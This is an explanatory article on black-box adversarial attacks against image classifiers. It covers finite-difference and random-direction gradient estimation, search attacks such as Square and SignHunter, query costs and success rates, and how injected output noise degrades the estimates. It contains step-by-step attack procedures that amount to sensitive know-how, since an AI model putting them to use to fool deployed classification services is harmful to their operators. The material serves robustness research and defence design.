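# Finite-difference gradient estimation against classifiers, and how injected randomness corrupts the estimates

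## Classifiers that answer queries, and why an attacker wants their gradient

Finite-difference gradient estimation estimates how a function's output changes with its input, without looking inside the function. It evaluates the function at two nearby points and divides the difference in output by the distance between the points. Attackers use it against classifiers, which are programs that sort photographs, files or recordings into a fixed list of classes. The estimate gives attackers a direction in which to alter an input until the classifier gets it wrong. Some defenders add randomness to every answer, so the difference between two answers contains noise as well as the change the attacker is trying to measure.

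### From an input to a margin

A classifier is a function whose input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. For a colour image, these are the red, green and blue intensities of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a research dataset of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Inception v3, an older network that sorts images into the thousand classes of the larger ImageNet dataset, takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers.

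The output is a score for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual arrangement. The network first computes a vector of unbounded scores $z(x)$, the logits. A last function, the softmax, then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that users read as probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

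The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the label is the same whether the scores are logits or probabilities. A forward pass is one run of the classifier from input to scores.

An attacker mostly cares about how far the classifier is from changing its label, and the margin loss measures this. Write $s_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$, whether logit or probability, and $y$ for the true class. Then

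$$L(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x)$$

which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, use this formula and count an attack as successful once it drives $L$ below zero, because some other class then has the top score. That is an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, which is harder.

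It matters whether the scores are logits or probabilities. Take three classes with logits 6, 3 and 1. The margin between the top two classes is 3 in logits and about 0.90 in probabilities. If a small change to the image lowers the first logit by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the logit margin falls by 0.2 and the probability margin by about 0.02. If the first logit is 15 instead, the same change still lowers the logit margin by 0.2 but lowers the probability margin by only about 0.000003, because the softmax is almost flat there. Carlini and Wagner ran into this flatness when comparing seven objectives for an attack. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did worst, and a difference of logits was among the best. For the cross-entropy objective, they measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around an ordinary image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest misclassified one. The flatness hindered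 their attacker even with exact gradients, and it is a bigger problem for an attacker who has to estimate such small differences from noisy answers.

### Small changes that cause errors

An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that the classifier gets wrong, though it differs only slightly from an input $x$ that the classifier gets right. Two common measures of the difference are the largest change to any single component, $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty$, and the Euclidean length of the whole change, $\lVert x' - x \rVert_2$. On CIFAR-10 the customary limit $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 components meets the first limit but has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the second limit.

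The unit of 1/255 comes from how images are stored. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should ignore smaller changes. They also gave the standard explanation of why classifiers fail to ignore small changes. Suppose a score is linear in the input's $d$ components, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every component by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\varepsilon m d$. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this effect grows with $d$, so many invisible changes to a large image can add up to a large change in the score. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same attack to work, and it did fool several kinds of network.

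### Following the gradient

The input gradient $\nabla L(x)$ is the list of $d$ slopes of the margin loss, one per component of the input. If the slope for some pixel value is positive, lowering that value a little lowers the margin. For a small change $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla L(x)$$

Suppose each $\delta_i$ may be at most $\varepsilon$ in size. The sum is then lowest when $\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, and the margin falls by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. This best move depends only on the sign of each gradient component. It is called the sign step, and Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (they wrote it with a plus because they were raising a training loss instead of lowering a margin). For a CIFAR-10 image with a limit of 8/255, the linear formula gives a fall of about 96 times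 the average $|g_i|$. Under a Euclidean limit, the best small move points directly opposite the gradient, so the sizes of the components matter too.

One big step trusts the linear formula too far. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_t))\big)$$

At each step the attacker computes the gradient at the current image, moves every component of the image by the step size $\eta$ against its slope, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which returns any component outside the limit to the edge of the allowed range. The variant without the sign function moves each component in proportion to its slope.

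In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested the strength of this attack by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. Their hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against this attack and 64% against weaker attacks without access to the network. The 18-point difference shows how much the gradient helped an attacker in 2017.

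The attacker doesn't need the full gradient, though. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which getting the signs of the top 20–30% of components right was enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Corrupting a modest share of the signs may therefore do little to stop an attack.

### What the attacker can see

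A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and may do. In the white-box model, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute all $d$ slopes at once by backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) extends this definition to random classifiers by assuming that the attacker knows the defence and the distribution of its random numbers, but not the numbers drawn for a particular input.

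In the black-box model, the attacker can only query the classifier. A query consists of one input and the classifier's answer, and it requires one forward pass. The answers don't include slopes, so the attacker has to infer the slopes from how the answers differ (the next section describes the estimators).

Services differ in how much each answer reveals. A score-based attack uses the class probabilities or logits returned for each query. A label-only attack, which many papers call decision-based or hard-label, uses only the predicted class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) cites real services of both kinds. Google Cloud Vision returned scores for some of the top classes, while Google Photos attached labels without scores. Liu and colleagues note that some deployed systems deliberately suppress the scores.

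Withholding scores forces an attacker to make more queries but doesn't prevent the attack. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, changing each component of the input by at most 0.05. With all the class probabilities, their attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624. With only the top label, it still succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, but the median rose to 2.7 million. Attacks have since come to need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that strong score-based attacks now need dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands.

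### Query budgets and success rates

Queries take time and money. One image-moderation service that Ilyas and colleagues looked at charged at least 2.40 US dollars per thousand after a free allowance, so a million queries came to about 2,400 dollars. Experiments represent this constraint with a query budget, which *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) defines as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. The budget also limits how many steps the attacker can take. If each gradient estimate takes 50 queries, a budget of 10,000 allows 200 steps of projected gradient descent, and using more queries per estimate leaves fewer steps.

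The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an error within both the budget and the limit on change. Some papers give the failure rate instead. Papers also calculate average query counts differently. *GRAPE* (2026) counts every forward pass that returns logits, up to and including the first with a negative margin, and assigns a failed attack the full budget. *STROKE* (2026) also assigns failures the full limit, but it counts rounds in which the attack evaluates a candidate. Fu and colleagues warn that producing one candidate can take several queries, so the number of rounds can differ from the number of forward passes.

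A randomized classifier may return a negative margin on one query only because of the noise, then label the same input correctly on the next. A success rate against such a classifier means little unless we know whether the experimenters checked the final input more than once.

A classifier without a defence is very easy to attack. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) compares three score-based attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 94.98% accuracy, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 and all 9,498 test images that the network classifies correctly. Two of the attacks succeeded on every image and the third on 99.81%. The attacks averaged between 107 and 233 queries per image, and the quickest had a median of 50. At the price above, these queries cost well under a dollar per image.

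### Why a defender might want random answers

The best-studied remedy is adversarial training, which improves robustness by putting adversarial examples into the training data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. Under a standard set of strong attacks at 8/255, their accuracy averaged 53.44%, and the most robust model reached 75.28%. On unaltered images, however, the average hardened model was 7.59 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture. Adversarial training also requires a new round of training, which the operator of a finished classifier may be unable or unwilling to pay for.

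Adding randomness when the classifier answers a query takes much less computation. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized each image to a random size and padded it with zeros at random before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, this method came second among 107 teams in a defence competition that year. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (2019) proposes drawing a random team of networks from a pool for every query. Other defenders add random noise, which Dashtbani and colleagues say can go in the input, the output scores, the weights or the hidden-layer features.

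This kind of protection has a poor record against attackers who have the model's weights. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' defence to 0% by optimising over many random transformations instead of relying on one. They could compute a gradient for each transformation, whereas an attacker who can only query the model has to compare its answers. The argument for adding noise is that it makes those comparisons unreliable. Query attacks find their direction from the exact feedback of consecutive queries, as Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) note in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. The defender usually cannot tell hostile queries from honest ones, so they add fresh noise to every query and try to keep it small enough that honest users still get the right label.

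Researchers disagree about whether this works. Qin and colleagues argue that averaging over repeated queries is of limited help to the attacker. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, who propose their own deterministic defence, argue that a determined attacker can average the noise away or simply make more queries.

Both sides are arguing about the same subtraction. Suppose the attacker queries $x$ and a nearby point $x'$, and let $n$ and $n'$ be the errors that the randomness puts into the two margins. The difference between the answers is

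$$\big(L(x') - L(x)\big) + (n' - n)$$

The first bracket contains what the attacker wants to know, and it shrinks as $x'$ moves closer to $x$. The second bracket need not shrink if the classifier draws new random numbers for every query, because each answer then contains its own noise. This noise can limit what the attacker learns from comparing two answers.

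## Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

A classifier that adds no noise always gives the same input the same scores, so the difference between its answers at two points is exactly the change in the margin. An attacker can turn such differences into a gradient, or something equally useful, in several ways that differ mostly in how many queries they need.

### Forward and central differences

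Take one component of the input, and let $f(t)$ be the margin when the attacker adds $t$ to that component and leaves the others alone. The attacker wants the slope $f'(0)$. If $f$ is smooth, its Taylor series gives the margin a short distance $\mu$ away:

$$f(\mu) = f(0) + \mu f'(0) + \frac{\mu^2}{2} f''(0) + \frac{\mu^3}{6} f'''(0) + \dots$$

The distance $\mu$ is the probe size. Subtracting $f(0)$ and dividing by $\mu$ gives the forward difference:

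$$\frac{f(\mu) - f(0)}{\mu} = f'(0) + \frac{\mu}{2} f''(0) + \dots$$

Its error is of order $\mu$, and it comes from the curvature of the function. The central difference probes both sides. In the series for $f(-\mu)$ the odd terms change sign and the even terms don't, so the subtraction removes the curvature term:

$$\frac{f(\mu) - f(-\mu)}{2\mu} = f'(0) + \frac{\mu^2}{6} f'''(0) + \dots$$

This error is of order $\mu^2$. Halving the probe size halves the error of a forward difference and quarters that of a central difference. But forward differences need only $d + 1$ queries to estimate $d$ components, because each component can reuse the same $f(0)$, while central differences need $2d$.

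A classifier with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two classes is enough to show this in numbers. Let the probability of the true class be

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(2a - b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2a-b)}}$$

At $a = b = 0.5$ this is 0.6225. The true slopes are $2p(1-p) = 0.470$ in $a$ and $-p(1-p) = -0.235$ in $b$. With $\mu = 0.1$, the attacker gets 0.6682 at $a = 0.6$ and 0.5744 at $a = 0.4$. The forward difference is $(0.6682 - 0.6225)/0.1 = 0.457$, and the central difference is $(0.6682 - 0.5744)/0.2 = 0.469$. Reducing $\mu$ to 0.01 cuts the forward error from 0.013 to 0.0012 and the central error from 0.0013 to about 0.00001.

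These formulas suggest making $\mu$ as small as possible, but rounding sets a lower limit. Suppose the service reports $p$ to four decimals. With $\mu = 0.00002$ the two answers of a central pair round to 0.6225 and 0.6224, and the estimated slope is 2.5, more than five times the true one. With $\mu = 0.00001$ both answers round to 0.6225 and the estimate is zero. In general, if each answer is off by at most $r$, rounding can shift the central difference by up to $r/\mu$. Adding this to the Taylor error and minimising the sum gives

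$$\mu_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{3r}{|f'''(0)|}\right)^{1/3}$$

In the example, with $r = 0.00005$, the best probe size is about 0.058, with a worst-case error of about 0.0013. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, treat the probe size as tunable because smaller probes are more accurate but less reliable. Random noise in the answers is also divided by $\mu$, and it is usually much larger than rounding error.

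The input can be rounded too. A probe of 0.0001 is far below 1/255, so it disappears when the attacker saves the image in 8 bits. Attacks with such small probes work only if the classifier accepts unrounded numbers.

### Probing one coordinate at a time

The direct way to get a whole gradient is to repeat the central difference for every component. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, worked out the cost for Inception v3: 536,406 queries for a single gradient, when an attack may need hundreds of steps. Their attack, zeroth order optimization or ZOO, therefore never computes a full gradient. It goes like this:

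1. Pick 128 of the image's numbers at random.
2. For each one, query the image with that number raised by 0.0001 and again with it lowered by 0.0001, which makes 256 queries in all.
3. Compute the 128 central differences and change those 128 numbers, using Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by running averages of past slopes and their squares.
4. Repeat with a new random selection.

One extra query at the unperturbed image also gives the curvature in each of the 128 coordinates. Chen and colleagues used these curvatures to take Newton steps, but Adam was faster.

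Their loss function matters as much as the sampling. Instead of the difference between two probabilities, they use the difference between their logarithms, cut off at a floor $-\kappa$:

$$\max\big\{\log p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} \log p_k(x),\ -\kappa\big\}$$

They report that the logarithm is essential, because well-trained networks often put almost all the probability on one class. It helps because all softmax probabilities share a denominator, which cancels in the difference, so $\log p_y - \log p_k = z_y - z_k$. The attacker sees only probabilities but can recover the logit margin, which doesn't flatten out as the softmax does. In the two-input example, $\log p - \log(1-p)$ equals $2a - b$, which is linear, so finite differences measure its slope exactly at any probe size. This works only if the service returns enough digits, because a probability rounded to zero has no finite logarithm.

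ZOO minimises the squared Euclidean length of the change to the image plus a constant times the loss, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. To save queries on large images, Chen and colleagues first search for a small 32 × 32 pattern of changes and enlarge it to the size of the image, then move to a 64 × 64 pattern when progress stalls. They also sample more often from regions where the attack has already changed the pixels most. Even so, according to *Prior Convictions*, the attack took hundreds of thousands of queries on an ImageNet classifier.

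Another early way to save queries was to estimate slopes for groups of components. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) describes how Bhagoji and colleagues did this in 2017, either by grouping components at random or by using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. If the attacker shifts a whole group together, one pair of queries gives the sum of the group's slopes. Dividing a CIFAR-10 image into groups of 16 leaves 192 groups, so each gradient takes 384 queries instead of 6,144. However, slopes of opposite sign within a group cancel out.

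### Probing in random directions

An attacker can also shift every component at once. Draw a random direction $u$ with $d$ components, query $x + \mu u$ and $x - \mu u$, and compute

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x + \mu u) - L(x - \mu u)}{2\mu}\, u$$

For small $\mu$ the fraction is approximately $\sum_j u_j g_j$, the slope of the margin along $u$. It is a single number, and multiplying it by $u$ spreads it back over all the components. It isn't obvious that this should give the gradient. To see that it does on average, let each $u_j$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The estimate for component $i$ is then

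$$\hat g_i = u_i \sum_j u_j g_j = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} u_i u_j g_j$$

because $u_i^2 = 1$. Each term in the last sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum averages to zero and leaves $g_i$.

The example classifier has slopes of 0.470 and −0.235. If $u = (1, 1)$, the slope along $u$ is 0.235 and the estimated gradient is (0.235, 0.235). If $u = (1, -1)$, the slope along $u$ is 0.705 and the estimate is (0.705, −0.705). The other two directions, $(-1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, give the same two estimates. The average over all four directions is the true gradient, (0.470, −0.235), but half of the directions give the wrong sign for $b$, even without any noise in the classifier.

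The variance of $\hat g_i$ is $\sum_{j \neq i} g_j^2$, the sum of the squares of all the other slopes. This is tolerable with two components, but with thousands, the effects of the other pixels obscure the slope for any one pixel. The total variance is $(d-1)\lVert g \rVert^2$, and averaging over $q$ independent directions divides it by $q$.

Two well-known attacks use this estimator:

- Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, draws each component as $\pm 1$. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses it for projected gradient descent, averaging several estimates per step. SPSA was originally defined with a division by $u_i$ instead of a multiplication. For $\pm 1$ the two are the same, but Gaussian components can be arbitrarily close to zero, so dividing by them gives estimates with infinite variance.
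- Natural evolution strategies, or NES, draws each component from a standard Gaussian distribution. In the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, each step uses 50 queries, in 25 mirrored pairs with $\mu = 0.001$. The attacker averages the 25 estimates and moves every component by 0.01 according to the sign of the average. The median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack on Inception v3 thus corresponds to 231 steps.

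With Gaussian directions there is also an exact statement that doesn't need a small $\mu$. Let $L_\mu(x)$ be the average of $L(x + \mu u)$ over all directions, which is a blurred version of the margin. Differentiating the Gaussian density under the average gives

$$\nabla L_\mu(x) = \frac{1}{\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \mu u)\, u\big]$$

So one query per direction would be enough on average, but such estimates vary greatly. In the example, with $\mu = 0.1$, each would be about 6.2 times $u$, while the true slopes are below 0.5. Subtracting $L(x)$ from every answer removes most of this variation and leaves the average unchanged, because $u$ averages to zero. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* that this subtraction is the same as the baseline in REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that subtracts a reference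 value from each reward to reduce variance. The mirrored query of NES and SPSA also removes most of the variation, and it cancels the curvature term too.

### How a poor estimate can still be useful

If an attacker uses $d$ pairs of queries on independent random directions, the error is still about as long as the gradient itself, whereas a full sweep of the coordinates uses the same number of pairs and leaves only the small Taylor error. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, find that Gaussian directions, unlike a full sweep, give a good enough estimate at each step only with some probability. Part of the error arises because independent directions overlap and measure some of the same things twice. Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025), in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order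 Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences*, use orthogonal directions instead, which gives a better estimate for the same number of queries.

An attacker doesn't need a precise estimate, however. Suppose for simplicity that all slopes of Inception v3 have the same size. With 25 pairs, the random error in each component is about $\sqrt{268{,}203/25} \approx 104$ times the slope. If that error is Gaussian, the attacker gets 50.4% of the signs right, barely better than guessing. For a CIFAR-10 image, the figure would be 53.6%.

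A sign step with 50.4% correct signs lowers the margin by about 0.8% as much as a step with all signs correct. Coordinate probing with the same 25 pairs would give 25 slopes almost exactly and nothing about the rest, and moving those 25 components by the same amount would lower the margin by only 0.009% as much as the fully correct step. Random directions do better by a factor of about 80 here because they let the attacker move every component at once. The wrong signs also change from one step to the next, so their effects largely cancel, while the small surplus of correct signs keeps lowering the margin.

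An attack can succeed even when the correct signs don't belong to the largest slopes. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the signs correctly and chose the rest at random, so about 60% were correct. One step of 0.05 in every component, using these signs, fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of images.

The number of directions to average depends on the query budget. *AutoZOOM* (2018), which replaced ZOO's coordinate probing with random directions, treats the choice as a trade-off between query count and estimation error.

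### Using what is already known about the gradient

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, the best available estimator when the attacker has no prior knowledge of the gradient. An attacker usually has some, however. The gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes, so an attacker can treat a square tile of $k \times k$ pixels as one unit and divide the number of unknowns by $k^2$.

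The bandit attack uses both facts. It takes its name from bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the result of the action they chose. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient, with one value per tile and colour. At each step they draw a random $u$, query the image shifted along $v + \delta u$ and along $v - \delta u$, and adjust $v$ toward whichever direction did better. Then they move the image along $v$. Because $v$ carries over from one step to the next, two gradient queries per step are enough.

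In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a budget of 10,000 queries and a limit on the largest change to any component, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Carrying the guess over reduced this to 11.6%, and adding tiles reduced it to 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, it needed 1,735 queries on average, while the full bandit attack needed 703.

### Keeping a change if the score falls

Some attacks check only whether a trial change lowered the score, instead of estimating a gradient. They never divide by a probe size, but they still need the classifier's scores, so they don't work when only the predicted label is available.

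The simplest is SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). The attacker picks a direction at random from a list of directions at right angles to each other, either single pixel values or low-frequency wave patterns. They add a small multiple of it to the image and keep the change if the probability of the true class falls. Otherwise they try subtracting it. Each direction takes at most two queries. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) point out two weaknesses of SimBA: each change is small, and later changes cannot undo a bad one because they are all at right angles to it.

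The Square attack makes large changes and can overwrite them later. For a limit $\varepsilon$ on each component, it starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which every colour value is shifted by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. At each iteration, the attacker picks a random square and, for each colour channel, sets the whole square to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ relative to the original image. The attacker then queries the classifier for the new margin and keeps the change only if the margin is below the lowest so far. Because that lowest margin is already known, each iteration needs one query instead of two. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as an optimiser reduces its step size.

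Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small square patches and are especially sensitive to square-shaped changes. They also prove that, on a smooth function, random search of this general kind reaches points where the gradient is close to zero, although one of the proof's assumptions doesn't directly hold for their squares.

SignHunter, the attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, searches for the signs of the gradient without estimating its size. The attacker starts with a random sign for every component and queries the image shifted by $\varepsilon$ times those signs. They then flip all the signs, then the first half, the second half, each quarter and so on, keeping a flip only if it helps. In the two-input example, with shifts of 0.1, it takes four queries:

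| Shift in $a$ | Shift in $b$ | $p$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | 0.646 | starting point |
| − | − | 0.599 | keep |
| + | − | 0.690 | undo |
| − | + | 0.550 | keep |

The result, − for $a$ and + for $b$, is the sign step that the true gradient would give. If finite differences approximate the slopes well, SignHunter is guaranteed to do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method after at most $2^{\lceil \log_2 d + 1 \rceil}$ queries, which is 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image. It usually succeeds with far fewer, because flipping a large block works like a vote among its components and can correct many signs at once.

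Square and SignHunter compare images that differ by as much as $2\varepsilon$ in many components. The NES attack of 2018 compares images that typically differ by about 0.002 per component. The search attacks therefore often rely on much larger score differences, which are easier to detect when the answers contain noise.

### Attack success without a defence

Dashtbani and colleagues ran these attacks in 2026 on undefended networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset, a limit of 0.05 per component and a budget of 10,000 queries. That limit is looser than the usual 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10. ZO-signSGD, like NES, takes steps using the sign of an estimated gradient.

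| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: success | Mean queries | ImageNet, ResNet-50: success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 347 | 99.34% | 1,406 |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.56% | 371 | 79.18% | 1,615 |
| Bandit | 100% | 213 | 99.6% | 428 |
| SignHunter | 100% | 213 | 100% | 314 |
| Square | 100% | 115 | 100% | 74 |

NES usually completes an attack on a CIFAR-10 image with far fewer queries than the 6,144 that one central-difference sweep would take. It needs about four times as many queries on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, though an ImageNet input of the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many components. Square needs fewer queries on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The two networks differ in more than input size, so this isn't a clean test of how query counts grow with dimension, but the results fit the idea that query counts increase most with input size for the attacks that rely most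 on random directions.

The results also depend on the network. On VGG-16, another CIFAR-10 classifier, NES succeeded on 99.03% of images but needed an average of 548 queries, while Square needed 261.

The averages cover only successful attacks, so they understate the queries used by an attack that often fails. If each failure counted as 10,000 queries, the ImageNet average would rise from 1,406 to about 1,463 for NES and from 1,615 to about 3,360 for ZO-signSGD.

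## The error when the two queries draw different randomness

The estimators in the last section rely on small differences between exact scores. Suppose the classifier adds random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every score it returns, and draws new noise for each query. The resulting error in the estimated slope depends on the probe size as much as on $\sigma$.

### Noise divided by a small step

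As before, let $f(t)$ be the score when the attacker adds $t$ to one component of the input. The attacker queries at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and receives $f(\mu) + e_1$ and $f(-\mu) + e_2$. The central difference is then

$$\frac{f(\mu) + e_1 - f(-\mu) - e_2}{2\mu} = \frac{f(\mu) - f(-\mu)}{2\mu} + \frac{e_1 - e_2}{2\mu}$$

The first term on the right is the noise-free estimate, which equals the slope plus a small Taylor error. The second term is pure noise. The variances of independent errors add up even when the errors are subtracted, so $e_1 - e_2$ has variance $2\sigma^2$. Dividing by $2\mu$ divides the variance by $4\mu^2$:

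$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{central}} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{4\mu^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{forward}} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

The forward difference divides the same noise by half the distance, so its standard deviation is twice as large. Moré and Wild (2010), in *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations*, derive the same two terms for computer simulations with noisy results.

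Without noise, a smaller probe gives a better estimate until rounding interferes. With independent noise, halving the probe doubles the standard deviation of the estimate. The two-input classifier from the last section has a true slope of 0.470 in $a$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, its estimates have these errors:

| Probe size $\mu$ | Taylor error, central | Noise, central (standard deviation) | Noise, forward (standard deviation) |
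|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000000001 | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.707 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0707 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.0013 | 0.00707 | 0.0141 |

At ZOO's probe size of 0.0001, the noise in the estimate is 15 times the slope. At 0.001, the probe size of the 2018 NES attack, it is 1.5 times the slope, and the estimate often has the wrong sign (the next section calculates how often). An honest user would hardly notice the injected randomness, because the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.6225, more than 100 standard deviations above one half.

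These formulas are for a single score. The margin is the difference between two scores, so if each score gets its own noise, the margin's noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, which replaces $\sigma$ in the formulas.

Forward differences also reuse the answer at the starting point for every slope estimate, so an error $e_0$ in that answer shifts every estimate by $-e_0/\mu$. With $\sigma = \mu = 0.001$, a typical $e_0$ moves all the estimates up or down together by about 1, which is more than twice the true slope in the example.

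Random directions spread the noise over the whole gradient. With directions of $\pm 1$, each pair adds $u_i(e_1 - e_2)/(2\mu)$ to the estimate for component $i$. Averaging over $q$ directions gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_i) = \frac{1}{q}\left(\sum_{j \neq i} g_j^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\right)$$

The sum is the interference from other pixels, which remains even when the classifier is exact. Noise doubles the variance only once $\sigma/(\sqrt{2}\mu)$ reaches about $\lVert g \rVert$, the length of the whole gradient. In coordinate probing, noise becomes a problem once the same ratio reaches the size of a single slope. If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, $\lVert g \rVert$ is about 55 times one slope. Random directions therefore tolerate far more noise at the same $\mu$, because shifting every pixel usually changes the score more than shifting one. But the shift is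 also $\sqrt{d}$ times as long, so curvature causes errors at a smaller $\mu$.

Even so, the score differences on real networks can be tiny. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (Aithal and Li, 2021) measured them on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, using random directions and a probe size of 0.001. The score changed by 0.0002 on average between the two queries of a pair, and the median change was 0.00000003. Adding independent noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ to each score gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.014, which is 70 times the average change.

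Taking logarithms, as ZOO does, doesn't remove this noise. For small noise $e$, $\log(p + e) \approx \log p + e/p$, so the logarithm multiplies both the noise and the change the attacker wants to measure by about $1/p$. If $\sigma$ is about as large as $p$, the noisy score may be negative, and its logarithm is then undefined.

### The best probe size

A larger probe reduces the noise but increases the Taylor error. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true slope, combines the two: it is the square of the Taylor error plus the variance of the noise. Suppose the third derivative of $f$ is at most $T$ in size everywhere between the two queries. The Taylor error of a central difference is then at most $T\mu^2/6$, so

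$$\text{mean squared error} \le \frac{T^2\mu^4}{36} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\mu$ to zero gives $T^2\mu^3/9 = \sigma^2/\mu^3$, and therefore

$$\mu_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{T}\right)^{1/3}$$

For a forward difference, let $B$ bound the second derivative. The sum to minimise is $B^2\mu^2/4 + 2\sigma^2/\mu^2$, which gives

$$\mu_{\text{best}} = 8^{1/4}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{B}} \approx 1.68\sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{B}}$$

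With these step sizes, the root-mean-square error is at most about $0.60\,T^{1/3}\sigma^{2/3}$ for the central difference and $1.19\sqrt{B\sigma}$ for the forward difference.

In the example, the third derivative in $a$ is at most 1 and the second is at most 0.385. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the best probe size for central differences is 0.144, with an error of at most 0.006, or 1.3% of the slope. The best probe size for forward differences is 0.086, with an error of at most 0.023, or 5%. So noise that overwhelms the estimate at a probe size of 0.0001 does little harm at 0.1. But the example is unusually smooth, and a deep network may curve much more over such a distance.

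The central-difference formula is the same as the rounding formula in the last section, with $\sigma$ in place of the largest rounding error $r$. *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version for errors that are bounded but not necessarily random. For forward differences it gives $2\sqrt{r/B}$, so only the constant changes, from 1.68 to 2.

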